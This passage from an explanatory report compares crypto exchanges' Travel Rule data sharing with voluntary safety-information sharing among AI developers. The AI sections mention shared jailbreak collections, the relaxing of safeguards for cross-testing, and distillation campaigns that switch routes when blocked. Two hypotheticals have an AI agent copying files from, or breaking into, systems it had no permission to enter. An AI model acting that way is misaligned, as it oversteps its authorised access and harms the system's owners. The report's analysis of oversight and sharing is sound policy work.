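- get approval from its own senior management
- document what each side is responsible for

These duties resemble those of a bank that provides services to a foreign bank. FATF is less strict and distinguishes Travel Rule checks from the rules on such "correspondent" relationships, because two exchanges can pass a transfer between them without having any other relationship. EU lawmakers chose the stricter model because they reasoned that relationships between exchanges are usually ongoing and repetitive.

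The work of vetting grows quickly with the number of exchanges. In a network of 200 members, it would take 39,800 assessments for every member to examine every other, but only 200 if the network examined each applicant once. The six AI developers that share information through the Frontier Model Forum would need only 30 assessments to vet one another, so the burden of vetting would be small.

Some closed networks have argued that their admission checks do part of this job, and have cited this as a reason not to connect to other networks. But FATF said exchanges must "independently assess counterparty risk" even if their network has screened its members, according to Notabene's *Clear Travel Rule Expectations* (2023), which summarises FATF's 2023 update on crypto. A can use the network's findings as evidence, but it remains responsible for the decision.

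Even a careful assessment of B can miss another exchange operating through one of B's accounts. In its July 2026 update, FATF (2026) describes offshore exchanges that pose as retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then use those accounts to process their own customers' transactions. Suppose Jonas's account at B is a front for such an exchange. B's licence and certificate are genuine, and "Jonas Berg" matches B's records, but the message doesn't identify the people who will eventually receive the money. These accounts handle far more money than a normal retail customer's account, but only a tiny share of B's total business. B has to find them by monitoring its own customers, which A can't do from outside.

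### How much checking exchanges do

In Notabene's 2023 industry survey, 52% of respondents said they sent Travel Rule transfers to all exchanges without applying any criteria or due diligence process. Notabene sells tools for reaching and assessing other exchanges, so it benefits if the industry thinks it needs help. Its post doesn't say how many responded or how it chose them. But the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. Some may have relied on the admission checks of a closed network they belonged to, which would be less careless than having no checks at all but still not what FATF requires.

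The survey also predates the application of the EU's rules at the end of 2024, so it's a poor guide to what European exchanges do now. FATF's 2026 update is newer and independent of the vendors, but FATF surveyed governments, so its figures don't show how many exchanges examine their partners. They do show how many countries have official records for an exchange to check. Leaving aside countries that ban crypto businesses or plan to, 76 of 130 governments said they had licensed or registered at least one. A year earlier, it was 76 of 117. The other 54 countries in the 2026 update have no local licence holders, so A can't look B up there.

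FATF's own assessors found less licensing than the survey answers suggest. Of the 149 countries assessed, 59 (40%) satisfactorily require crypto businesses to be licensed or registered. Notabene gives FATF's figure for 2023 as 30%, so there has been some progress. The survey answers are less reliable than the assessments because governments reported on themselves. Some said they had inspected crypto businesses but had never licensed one.

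In 2023 FATF gave three reasons why exchanges struggled with these checks, according to Notabene. Many exchanges still had no licence, many countries published no list of those that did, and some Travel Rule tools could identify only companies that subscribed to the same tool. Governments also differed in how much checking they required. In FATF's survey that year, 47% had measures to ensure that their exchanges dealt with regulated or Travel Rule-compliant partners, or otherwise reduced the risk, while 26% let exchanges deal with any partner, regardless of licence or compliance. FATF still expected exchanges in those countries to avoid sending customer data to unsuitable companies, though no local rule required it.

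### What EU law requires exchanges to send and delete

Once A accepts B, data protection law governs what A may send and what B may do with it. The EU has the most detailed rules. Its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in general, and the Transfer of Funds Regulation adds terms for the Travel Rule.

The GDPR requires data minimisation, meaning that a company should process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. Lawmakers have mostly decided what data a Travel Rule message needs by listing what A must send. A chooses only how to identify Mina. Sending her date and place of birth discloses fewer items than sending her address and identity numbers, but a date of birth is hard to change if someone steals it.

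Under the European Union regulation, exchanges may use the data only to prevent money laundering and terrorist financing, not for commercial purposes. For example, B may not email Mina an offer of lower fees, even though A has just told it that she is an active crypto customer. This restriction addresses an obvious worry about making rivals exchange customer data. A would find it hard to detect a violation, though, because Mina might reasonably assume that B had found her through ordinary advertising.

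Both exchanges must keep the data for five years and then delete it. Lawmakers chose a long period because investigators may not know which transfer or person they are looking for until months or years later. A member state can add up to five years if it has assessed that this is necessary and proportionate. FATF sets five years as a minimum, so an exchange in a country that follows only FATF's standard may be allowed to keep the data longer.

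The regulation also makes exchanges help enforce the rule against their competitors, by requiring the receiving exchange to deal with incomplete messages. If Mina's data are missing, B must reject the transfer, return the coins, or ask A for the data before letting Jonas use the coins. If A repeatedly fails to provide data, B can issue warnings and set deadlines, but if A doesn't improve, B must eventually refuse its transfers or restrict or end the relationship. B must also report A's failures to the authorities.

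The European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on information requirements in relation to transfers of funds*, which now apply, explain how exchanges should detect and handle incomplete transfers. Member states must provide penalties for breaches of the regulation, and these can extend to the managers responsible. They must set certain minimum penalties for some breaches, including repeated failure to send the data and serious failure to keep records. These minimums don't cover commercial misuse of the data, but general penalties and GDPR fines can still apply.

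### How a legal duty makes sharing lawful

Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for everything it does with personal data. There are six: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's life, a public task, and the company's or someone else's "legitimate interests". A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU or member state law, so neither FATF's standard nor a South Korean or US statute qualifies.

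The Transfer of Funds Regulation creates such an obligation, so A doesn't need Mina's permission to send her name to B, and she can't stop A by withdrawing consent. The obligation is even more useful for Jonas's data, because he isn't A's customer, has no contract with A and may not know that Mina has typed his name into A's website. Without the legal duty, A would need another justification for collecting his data and passing it on.

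A company that shares personal data voluntarily would usually have to rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis. It has to identify a genuine interest, show that sharing is necessary for it, and weigh it against the interests and rights of the people concerned. Consent works poorly when the purpose is to catch wrongdoing, because the wrongdoers would refuse.

| | Exchange with a Travel Rule duty | Company that shares voluntarily |
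|---|---|---|
| Usual ground under the GDPR | Legal obligation | Legitimate interests |
| Who decides which data to share | Lawmakers, through a fixed list | The company, which must justify its choice |
| Who weighs the person's privacy against the purpose | Mostly lawmakers, in advance | The company, which may have to defend its judgement |
| Right to object to the processing | No | Yes; the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds |
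| How long to keep the data | A period set by law | As long as the company can show it needs them |

Voluntary sharing is therefore harder to defend, but the GDPR doesn't rule it out. Its introductory text recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests if the processing is strictly necessary. An AI developer that wants to warn a rival about a banned user in Europe would have to make a similar argument, since no law requires the warning.

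The Travel Rule duty covers only the data on the list, and the standard message identifies Mina without indicating whether A distrusts her. If A suspects that Mina is laundering money, the duty doesn't give it grounds to tell B, and doing so might even be illegal. Under FATF's standards, an exchange that suspects a crime has to report it to the national financial intelligence unit, and the law should prohibit its staff from revealing that report. The standards also call for legal protection for exchanges and staff that breach confidentiality by reporting. B may still ask A for more information about a risky transaction, and FATF wants Travel Rule tools to provide a channel for such questions.

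### Sending data outside the EU

A legal duty to send the data doesn't remove the GDPR's separate restrictions on sending them abroad. Suppose A is in Paris and B is outside the EU. If the European Commission has decided that B's country protects personal data adequately, as it has for Japan and Switzerland, A can send the data much as it would within the EU. Otherwise, A normally needs safeguards such as a contract in which B accepts standard data protection terms. The GDPR also has narrow exceptions, including one for important reasons of public interest. The Transfer of Funds Regulation notes that all member states recognise the fight against money laundering as an important public interest, which helps an exchange that invokes this exception. But relying on an exception for thousands of routine transfers is riskier than having a contract.

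A also has to assess whether B can receive and keep the data in compliance with the GDPR. EU lawmakers acknowledged that B sometimes can't, in which case A can't lawfully send the data. Two rules in the regulation that apply to this situation are hard to reconcile. The first is that A may not carry out any transfer until it has met all the requirements for sending the data. The second is that the EBA must issue guidelines on whether to "execute, reject, return or suspend" a transfer when A can't meet the data protection requirements, which implies that A may sometimes make the transfer without sending the data.

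FATF resolves this conflict more openly by letting A send the coins but withhold the data. An exchange can also avoid the problem by refusing transfers to companies in countries with weak data protection, but its customers then can't send coins to the honest companies there either.

### Privacy objections and the replies to them

Critics can object that the Travel Rule exposes everyone's data to catch a few criminals. Mina's data go to B even if nobody suspects her of anything and, in the EU, even if she sends only five euros. EU lawmakers reply that crypto makes it easy to split a large payment automatically into many small ones, using a new address for each. With a threshold, criminals would know how small to make the payments. Splitting is a real problem, but it doesn't prove that every small transfer needs the full set of data. The EU could have adopted FATF's lighter requirements for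 transfers below 1,000 euros. The European Commission has to report on the costs and benefits of a threshold by the end of June 2027.

Another objection is that more companies can end up holding a customer's data. A already held Mina's date of birth, and after the transfer B may hold it too, for at least five years. If she sends coins to customers of ten exchanges, ten more companies can end up with her details, and she chose none of them for their security. Encryption protects the message in transit, but not the details B has decrypted and copied into its own systems.

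Such records are valuable to criminals. In a breach that Coinbase disclosed in May 2025, criminals bribed customer support workers outside the United States to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers, including names, home addresses and images of identity documents. They wanted to use the details to impersonate Coinbase and trick people into handing over their crypto. The data came from Coinbase's customer support tools and not from TRUST, so the case isn't evidence against the Travel Rule networks. But it shows that a large, regulated exchange can lose customer data through its own workers, and a partner would not have discovered that risk by checking the exchange's certificate or licence.

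The data also reveal more in crypto than they would in banking. If A knows that an Ethereum address belongs to Jonas, it can see other payments to that address on the public ledger, including ones unrelated to Mina. Mina is less exposed if A pays its customers' withdrawals from a shared wallet, because B can't tell from the ledger which of the other payments were hers. Exchanges can reduce Jonas's exposure by giving customers a new deposit address for each payment, although many reuse addresses because it's simpler.

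Defenders of the rule can cite the ban on commercial use, the duty to delete the data and the option of withholding them from an insecure partner. These protections are strongest when both exchanges are in the EU, where a regulator can inspect either one. When B is outside the EU, Mina's protection depends much more on how carefully A examined B and on whether A would give up a profitable connection over poor security.

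Circle's prototype gives customers more control by notifying them when another company requests their data and letting them cancel the transfer instead of sharing the data. This would give Mina a choice without weakening the rule, since A doesn't need to send her data if there is no transfer. But this works only because a transfer triggers the sharing, so a user whom an AI developer has banned would have nothing to cancel.

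## Did the legal duty make exchanges share?

Exchanges built the Travel Rule networks in response to FATF's standard, mostly before their own regulators enforced it. But no public figure shows what share of transfers now carries customer data, and most countries with a Travel Rule law have yet to act against an exchange under it.

### From the standard to wider use

When FATF extended the Travel Rule to crypto-assets in June 2019, exchanges had no practical way to comply. In a review a year later, FATF (2020) reported that encryption keys and certificates had already existed, but no tool had used them to meet the whole rule instantly and securely. By the time of that review, an industry group had agreed on a first common message format, and several tools had launched or were in testing. FATF did not name the format, but its description fits IVMS101.

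| When | Law and enforcement | Networks and tools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | FATF extends the Travel Rule to crypto-assets | No tool covers the whole rule |
| November 2019 | | Riegelnig proposes OpenVASP |
| First half of 2020 | 15 of the 32 surveyed jurisdictions that regulate exchanges have a Travel Rule | First common message format and first tools |
| October 2020 | | 25 US firms publish the design that becomes TRUST |
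| February to April 2022 | South Korea starts enforcing in March | TRUST launches, and the two Korean networks connect a month after the rule takes effect |
| End of 2024 | The EU's rule starts to apply | |
| 2026 | 91 jurisdictions report a Travel Rule law | TRUST has over 195 members |

South Korea is the clearest case of firms building before enforcement, since both of its networks existed when the rule took effect. OpenVASP and TRISA date from 2019 and 2020, when most countries had no Travel Rule for crypto. But FinCEN already applied the American rule to crypto when the 25 firms published their design for TRUST.

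Use of existing networks mostly grew after enforcement. TRUST had just over 90 members in February 2024 and more than twice as many two years later. The EU's rule took effect in between and probably helped, but its effect is hard to separate from the growth of the crypto business.

Regulators and exchanges spent the first two years waiting for each other. Some of the 15 jurisdictions with a Travel Rule in early 2020 said they were enforcing it, but several had postponed enforcement until better tools existed. The 17 that regulated exchanges but had no Travel Rule mostly cited the lack of adequate tools too. Exchanges had little reason to pay for tools that few regulators required.

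FATF's second review, in 2021, found that neither the laws nor the technology had advanced far enough. The law firm Hogan Lovells noted in its summary that the lack of national rules had become a disincentive. The Block's *Making sense of FATF’s latest 12-month crypto review* reported that only 17 jurisdictions thought the tools were good enough, and that FATF feared crypto companies were less motivated than a year earlier. An international standard was enough to start the work, but progress slowed when national laws did not follow.

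### How many countries have a Travel Rule law

FATF's surveys of governments show rapid growth since 2023:

| Survey | Jurisdictions with a Travel Rule law | Jurisdictions counted | Share | Had acted against an exchange under the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35 | 90 | 39% | – |
| 2024 | 65 | 94 | 69% | 17 |
| 2025 | 85 | 117 | 73% | 35 |
| 2026 | 91 | 109 | 83% | 36 |

These percentages leave out many countries. FATF excludes those that ban crypto businesses outright or plan to, and it does not put the Travel Rule questions to governments that are still deciding whether to regulate exchanges. Of the 205 jurisdictions in its network, 58 did not answer the 2026 survey, and FATF (2026) assumes they have made no progress. Across all 205, 44% reported a Travel Rule law. Excluding the 21 that reported a complete ban, and so have no lawful exchanges to regulate, the figure is just under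 half.

The changing denominator also accounts for about half of the latest apparent increase. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of jurisdictions with a law rose by six, while the number counted fell by eight. If FATF had counted 117 jurisdictions again, the 2026 share would have been 78%.

As with licensing, FATF's assessors report less progress than governments do in the survey. By April 2026 the assessors had found that 43 of 149 jurisdictions (29%) met or mostly met the requirement that includes the Travel Rule, up from 27 of 138 (20%) a year earlier. This requirement also covers other preventive measures, such as customer checks, so a country can fail it for reasons unrelated to the Travel Rule. Some countries may also have improved their laws since they were assessed.

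### Few regulators have acted

By 2024, 17 of the 65 jurisdictions with a law had taken action focused on the Travel Rule, according to FATF (2024). This count is generous because it includes written findings and directives as well as penalties. The number rose to 35 in 2025 but only to 36 in 2026. The governments that answered were not exactly the same each year, but there is little sign that enforcement has kept growing.

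The 2026 report gives inconsistent figures for the share of jurisdictions with a law that have not yet acted. The summary has "almost half", but the body gives 55 of 91, or 60%. The second figure is more reliable because it comes with a count.

FATF suggests that enforcement of the Travel Rule is limited because many countries passed their laws only recently and are still setting up supervision. Others may have open cases or be helping exchanges fix their problems. Recent passage is a fair explanation for new laws, but 65 jurisdictions already had a Travel Rule law in 2024. Regulators also act more often against exchanges on other matters. Of the 95 jurisdictions that require exchanges to have a licence or registration, 67 reported enforcement or other administrative action of some kind.

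The regulators that did act found several kinds of failure:

- Exchanges collected poor-quality data, which made it harder to screen customers and report suspicious activity.
- They sent the data late.
- They left some crypto-assets out of their Travel Rule systems.
- They missed the legal start date, or did not exchange data with certain foreign companies.

One regulator told FATF that it would penalise exchanges for non-compliance even though incompatible networks made it harder to comply. Another issued orders to an exchange whose tool sent data late or did not cover all crypto-assets. In those countries, at least, an exchange can't avoid responsibility by blaming its software supplier.

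In Europe, more countries have passed a Travel Rule law than have applied it. In FATF's 2025 survey, 24 members of MONEYVAL, the Council of Europe's anti-money-laundering committee, had such a law. But MONEYVAL's *Practice of Using Virtual Assets, Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2025), which draws mainly on a questionnaire answered by 25 jurisdictions, found that only 46% had put the rule into operation. It also found that penalties specifically for Travel Rule violations were "almost absent". It concludes that compliance will remain "more of a legal formality than a fully functional safeguard" until countries improve guidance, training and data collection.

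That verdict may be slightly too harsh. MONEYVAL acknowledges that some countries may punish the same failures under other laws, and some supervisors began Travel Rule training only after the EU's regulation took effect. But MONEYVAL's members supervise exchanges themselves and have little reason to understate their own work.

In June 2025, FATF published *Best Practices on Travel Rule Supervision* to help regulators. FATF said in its announcement that countries "may consider" the paper's examples of good practice. The examples for the private sector include supervisors' discussions with companies that led to industry initiatives, dedicated working groups and training, and wider partnerships between companies and public authorities. In a more forceful update that month, FATF called on countries to supervise exchanges effectively and enforce the rule against those that don't comply.

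Some supervisors in MONEYVAL's survey test an exchange's Travel Rule system before granting a licence or during an on-site inspection. Testing should reveal more than reading the written policy, because the supervisor can see whether a message reaches another company.

### The sunrise problem

Suppose exchange A is in a country that enforces the Travel Rule, and exchange B is in one with no such law. A must send Mina's details with her 2 ETH. B doesn't have to join a network, confirm that it holds Jonas's address or compare his name with its records. A can refuse the transfer and disappoint Mina, or go ahead without a proper exchange of data and risk a penalty. It can also refuse to do business with B unless B follows the rule anyway.

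This is called the sunrise problem because regulation, like sunrise, arrives at different times in different countries. It can also discourage governments from acting early. If only one country has the rule, its exchanges must deal only with one another to comply fully. TRM Labs, a company that sells software for tracing crypto payments, describes a "vicious cycle" in which nobody wants to move first.

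In 2020, some exchanges proposed an exemption from sending data until the receiving exchange had a licence or a working Travel Rule system. The exemption would have removed the immediate difficulty but rewarded companies for staying unlicensed or not installing a system. FATF left its standard unchanged.

Many governments have softened their rules instead. In the 2024 survey, 26 of the 80 jurisdictions that had a Travel Rule or were introducing one gave exchanges a grace period or phased in the requirements. For example, some set a higher threshold at first or let exchanges process the data manually with a short delay.

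Other governments restrict which foreign companies their exchanges may deal with. FATF counted 36 such jurisdictions among the 65 with a law:

| What the country allows | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|
| Only foreign exchanges that have a licence or registration and follow the Travel Rule | 15 |
| Only foreign exchanges that have a licence or registration | 5 |
| Only exchanges from specified countries that are licensed, follow the Travel Rule, or both | 4 |
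| Unlicensed foreign exchanges, if the domestic exchange takes steps to reduce the risk | 12 |

Another ten, or 15% of the jurisdictions with a law, let their exchanges deal with any foreign company.

Under the strictest restrictions, the sunrise problem puts pressure on foreign companies. If B wants to receive transfers from the 15 jurisdictions in the first row, it has to follow the Travel Rule even if its own government doesn't require it. A national law can therefore affect exchanges abroad, as long as they value access to that country's customers.

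The problem has shrunk as more countries have passed laws, but countries still change their rules separately. RegAlert's *FATF Travel Rule*, a regulatory tracker, lists two recent examples. Taiwan amended its rules in October 2026 to make crypto transfers more transparent, and in November FinCEN withdrew a proposal on Travel Rule duties that would have covered crypto.

### Faults in the tools

Even when both exchanges are legally required to share information, their software may not let them comply. In its 2023 update, FATF found that many Travel Rule tools did not fully meet its standard, and a year later it said some of the faults remained.

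One fault was that data arrived late. If Mina's data arrive several hours after the coins, B may have let Jonas withdraw the money before it could check her name against sanctions lists. The data might still help a later investigation, but they can't prevent the payment. When data are late, the exchanges also have less opportunity to examine each other before doing business.

Some tools covered only certain crypto-assets, so an exchange might be able to send the required data for Bitcoin and Ethereum but not for the smaller coins it also offers. FATF advises exchanges to ask suppliers about such gaps and to have an alternative method ready. If an exchange has no alternative, a customer could avoid the data requirement by choosing a coin the tool doesn't cover.

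Limited reach is harder to fix because the fix depends on other companies. If A can't find B on its own network, it may conclude that Jonas's address is a private wallet. A could then send the coins under the rules for private wallets and never send B the data. The transfer would look normal in A's records, even though B could have received the data through another network.

FATF doesn't require networks to connect, but urges them to become more compatible. Companies told FATF that different designs and data protection rules were still obstacles in 2024. An exchange can join several networks, but this requires more software, fees and staff time. Some exchanges were instead building their own tools. Seven more jurisdictions reported this in the 2024 survey, compared with three in 2023, and one government delegation doubted that these tools would let exchanges comply.

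Companies also told FATF that some tools were built for transfers between two individual customers and fit poorly when a professional trader or broker is involved. A broker's transfer can combine many clients' orders, so a form with one sender and one recipient may leave out the people whose money is moving.

### What share of transfers carries the data?

VerifyVASP told the European Banking Authority that it had processed more than seven million Travel Rule messages. Companies also told FATF in 2024 that the transaction volume passing through Travel Rule tools was growing. These reports are good evidence that the networks are in use.

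But they don't show how many transfers went without a message. Calculating that share requires the total number of transfers between exchanges, which the public ledger doesn't show. The exchanges know more, but an exchange that mistakes another exchange for a private wallet will also miscount. Adding up the networks' figures wouldn't give the total either, and the networks may count messages differently.

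Supervisors could collect better data. Latvia's arrangements include quarterly reports on crypto transfers, and Gibraltar has considered asking exchanges to report transfers that don't comply with the rule, according to MONEYVAL. Gibraltar's approach would be especially useful because it would count failures as well as successes. A sharing scheme for AI developers would face the same measurement problem, since the number of warnings companies sent is little guide to how many they withheld.

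### Has the data helped to catch criminals?

There is little published evidence on whether the Travel Rule helps in practice. In principle, an exchange can stop a payment when it recognises a name on a sanctions list, and investigators can find out who was behind a transfer. But there seem to be no public statistics on how often a Travel Rule message has led to either.

Exchanges file suspicious transaction reports with the authorities, but none of those covered by MONEYVAL's survey clearly identified a Travel Rule failure as the reason for filing. The Travel Rule data may still have been useful, since an exchange might notice a suspicious name in a message and not mention in its report where the name came from. MONEYVAL thinks the absence of such reports could reflect a very early stage of implementation or weak systems for detecting and reporting problems.

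The number of suspicious transaction reports is also a poor measure of the rule's effect. In Gibraltar, which adopted its Travel Rule regulations in 2021, crypto businesses filed 8% of all reports in 2022 and 30% in 2024. In Latvia, they filed six reports in 2024, or 0.11% of the national total. Gibraltar's increase could come from better monitoring, more customers or closer supervision. Exchanges were already filing many reports before most countries had a Travel Rule. Nineteen jurisdictions told FATF that they had received 134,500 reports from exchanges between 2018 and March 2020.

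Crime figures are also hard to interpret. FATF describes a financial group in Cambodia that laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, while dozens of countries were adopting the Travel Rule. Such cases show that the rule hasn't stopped large-scale laundering, but we can't tell from them how much there would have been without it. Criminals also often move money through private wallets and informal brokers, where the rule has little or no reach.

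Criminals may have changed their methods to avoid the rule. FATF reports that some pass coins through several private wallets to distance themselves from exchanges that collect the data. Some exchanges warned in 2020 that burdensome rules could push customers towards private wallets, but according to FATF, governments and companies agreed that the volume going through these wallets fell in 2023. Few countries can check this themselves, as only 31 of 133 said in 2026 that they collect and assess figures on transfers between private wallets.

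### Did the law create the networks or only formal compliance?

Timing is the strongest evidence that the law created the networks. Exchanges had traded crypto-assets for years without a complete system for sending one another customer data, and several projects appeared within about a year of FATF's decision. Sharing costs an exchange money and gives competitors information about its customers, so this many exchanges probably wouldn't have started at once unless they expected a legal duty. Some networks are also commercial products, but the Travel Rule created most of the demand for them.

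The argument that exchanges complied only formally rests on what happened afterwards. Companies told FATF in 2024 that gaps between countries and weak enforcement had not encouraged more exchanges to apply the rule, even where it was already law. This complaint is partly self-interested, because exchanges that comply want their competitors to bear the same costs. But it fits the enforcement record and Notabene's observation in early 2025 that many TRUST members had not yet started using the network.

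A legal duty therefore seems to have been enough to get networks built, but regular use seems to have depended more on whether a regulator checked. The first conclusion is better supported, because researchers can date a network's launch but can't yet measure its use. FATF's standard also applied to every major crypto market at the same time, so there is no good comparison group to show what exchanges would have shared if no law had been coming.

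## What do AI developers tell one another now?

Crypto exchanges built their networks when a legal duty to share information was in force or on the way, so their record can't show how much rivals would share without that duty. AI developers offer a closer example of voluntary sharing. Six of them have had a written agreement to share safety information since March 2025, and no law requires them to use it. Several looser arrangements have also appeared, most of them in 2026.

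### The agreement of March 2025

The agreement grew out of informal notices. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that before the signing, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreak vulnerabilities and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had found. The Forum also spent about a year working out with its members' experts and lawyers what the companies could exchange and what legal protection they needed.

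All of the Forum's member companies signed. They may share three categories of information:

| Category | What it covers | Examples the Forum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model misbehave, corrupted training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it | Possible attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack |
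| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; model autonomy |

A jailbreak signature clearly counts as a vulnerability. Misuse reports are harder to classify, because the threats category covers attacks on models. Someone who gets a model to write ransomware without defeating any safeguard has misused the model but hasn't attacked it. "Potential threat actors" might include such a person, but the Forum's public summaries don't make this clear.

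The agreement has no category for safety incidents. If an AI agent copied files from a system it had no permission to enter, its developer could report the underlying flaw as a vulnerability and the agent's behaviour as a sign of model autonomy. But none of the three categories requires an account of what happened, who was harmed and how the company responded.

The Frontier Model Forum says it deliberately kept the scope narrow. In its May 2026 paper, it argues that a vague mandate can swamp companies with messages of little use and leave out the people who most need a warning, because nobody has the job of receiving it. The Travel Rule avoids this problem because each transfer identifies one recipient. The Forum instead limits the topics and brings together the teams at each company that work on them.

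### What a recipient may do with the information

The agreement also limits how a company may use what a rival tells it. The Forum's May 2026 paper lists nine permitted uses:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection | Improve its detection systems and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe model development | Adjust its training for safety, for example by generating training data that closes a known gap |
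| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design safety and security tests, including staged attacks on a model |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and make independent evaluations possible |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
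| Monitoring | Improve systems that detect odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

These limits serve the same purpose as the EU law that bans commercial use of Travel Rule data, but they are terms that the Forum's companies agreed among themselves.

The line between safety and commerce is also harder to draw for AI. A company that trains its model on a rival's collection of jailbreaks gets a safer model, and business customers may choose it for that reason. The "safe model development" category plainly allows such training.

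Information about dangerous capabilities is more commercially sensitive. If one developer tells another that its next model is much better at finding software flaws, the recipient learns how far ahead its rival is. The recipient may intend to use that knowledge only for safety, but its managers can't forget it when they plan their next model. The first developer would struggle to prove that they had taken it into account.

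### What the companies shared in the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had "successfully shared the covered information", and mentioned security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop material on "dual-use prompts", including documents on how models should answer and datasets for testing models. These prompts are requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about how a virus spreads.

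The repositories suggest that members exchange collections of jailbreaks as well as single warnings. A developer that receives a collection can run every entry against its own model to see which ones work.

By May the Forum was claiming more, writing that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That may well be true, but those firms fund the Forum, and it has published no outside review. Its announcements describe no flaw that one company fixed because another had warned it. They also don't give the number of messages, so "successfully shared" could mean one large file or hundreds of alerts. They don't make clear whether all six companies contributed, so one could have received all the information without sending any.

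The Forum has not published the agreement, but in its announcements it describes the agreement as voluntary and says that it "enables" members to share information, which suggests that no member has to. The announcements list no penalty for a company that fails to share a serious vulnerability or misuses what it receives.

Felstead noted in November 2025 that very few details of how the sharing worked were public. The Forum has since published the permitted uses but little about the mechanics. Outsiders still don't know whether a warning goes to all members or only some, or whether the Forum's staff can read it. By contrast, anyone can look up how a TRISA message travels and what the receiving exchange signs. The companies have good reason to keep secret any jailbreaks that work, but they could publish a yearly count of messages without helping an attacker.

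### Who is outside the agreement

The Forum restricted sharing to its own members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. That excludes Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, the Canadian developer Cohere, and every Chinese developer, as well as Nvidia and the startup Reflection, which both offer open models. Governments and independent researchers have no access under the agreement, although the Forum's founding mandate included sharing with governments and others.

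The membership appears stable. Felstead listed the same six companies in November 2025 as the Forum did in May 2026. In February the Forum said it intended to pilot sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it was still working on this. Its standing page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three announcements, the latest from May 2026, and none reports a new member, a withdrawal or the start of the pilot.

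Letting in more companies increases the risk of leaks. A jailbreak that one member has reported may still work on other members' models until those members fix it, so a newcomer with poor security could leak working attacks. The crypto networks deal with a similar risk by vetting applicants. The Forum hasn't said how it would choose or check the first outsiders.

### Sharing about distillation

In April 2026 the press reported that American developers had begun to share information about attempts to copy their work through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but a company can also copy some of a rival's work by sending the rival's model a huge number of requests and training on the answers.

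A September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI on distillation by Chinese companies helps to explain why they would. The three American security agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the companies send their requests through several routes:

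- directly to the developer's own service
- through cloud providers that offer the same model
- through resellers whose systems automatically hide who the user is
- through "transfer stations", a grey market of proxies that get around geographic restrictions

When a developer blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of engineers. According to the agencies, the companies spread the work over many providers so that no single provider can detect the whole campaign.

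The advisory is direct evidence that some bad actors target several AI developers at once. Each American developer may see only an unremarkable number of requests from an unfamiliar reseller, and the pattern appears only when several developers compare their records. But it describes large companies that copy models for commercial gain. It doesn't show that criminals banned by one developer open accounts with another, although that would take much less effort.

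Distillation can fit the Forum's threats category, since it often involves unauthorised access. But if the warnings go only to Forum members, they won't reach one of the targets, SpaceXAI, which isn't a member.

Warnings about distillation are also easy for rivals to share, because they describe an outsider's behaviour rather than a flaw in the sender's own model, and every recipient has a commercial reason to act on them. A developer's willingness to share them is therefore weak evidence that it would tell its rivals if one of its own agents had broken into a customer's system.

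### OpenAI and Anthropic's direct exchanges

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. They relaxed some of the models' safeguards so that the tests could run, and both published their findings that August. Felstead cites the exercise as an example of joint safety testing, which he thinks can reveal blind spots unique to one developer.

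In such a cross-evaluation, a developer grants access to its models and a rival decides what to look for, so the rival may find problems that the developer missed or would have kept quiet. But the method can't reveal what happens inside the company, such as an accident during training. The 2025 exercise was also a pilot, on models that the public could already use.

More recently, both companies have made disclosures that bear on cryptography. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in early December that the National Security Agency had urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards after them. It isn't clear whether the two companies coordinated the disclosures or told each other what they knew.

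A model that could find weaknesses in widely used cryptography would have what the Forum calls a capability of concern. Another developer with a similarly strong model would want to know early so that it could restrict what its own users can do. It is also unknown whether the Forum's other members heard about the disclosures before everyone else.

### The safety talks and the planned standards body

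Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters on 15 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared the talks to cooperation among airlines and saw no need for an antitrust waiver.

The main known product of this cooperation is a plan for a standards body. It grew out of a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He wanted an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful models before their release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers.

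Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). They then decided to go ahead without the government and aimed to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the September report in The Information that first described the plan in detail. The group's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

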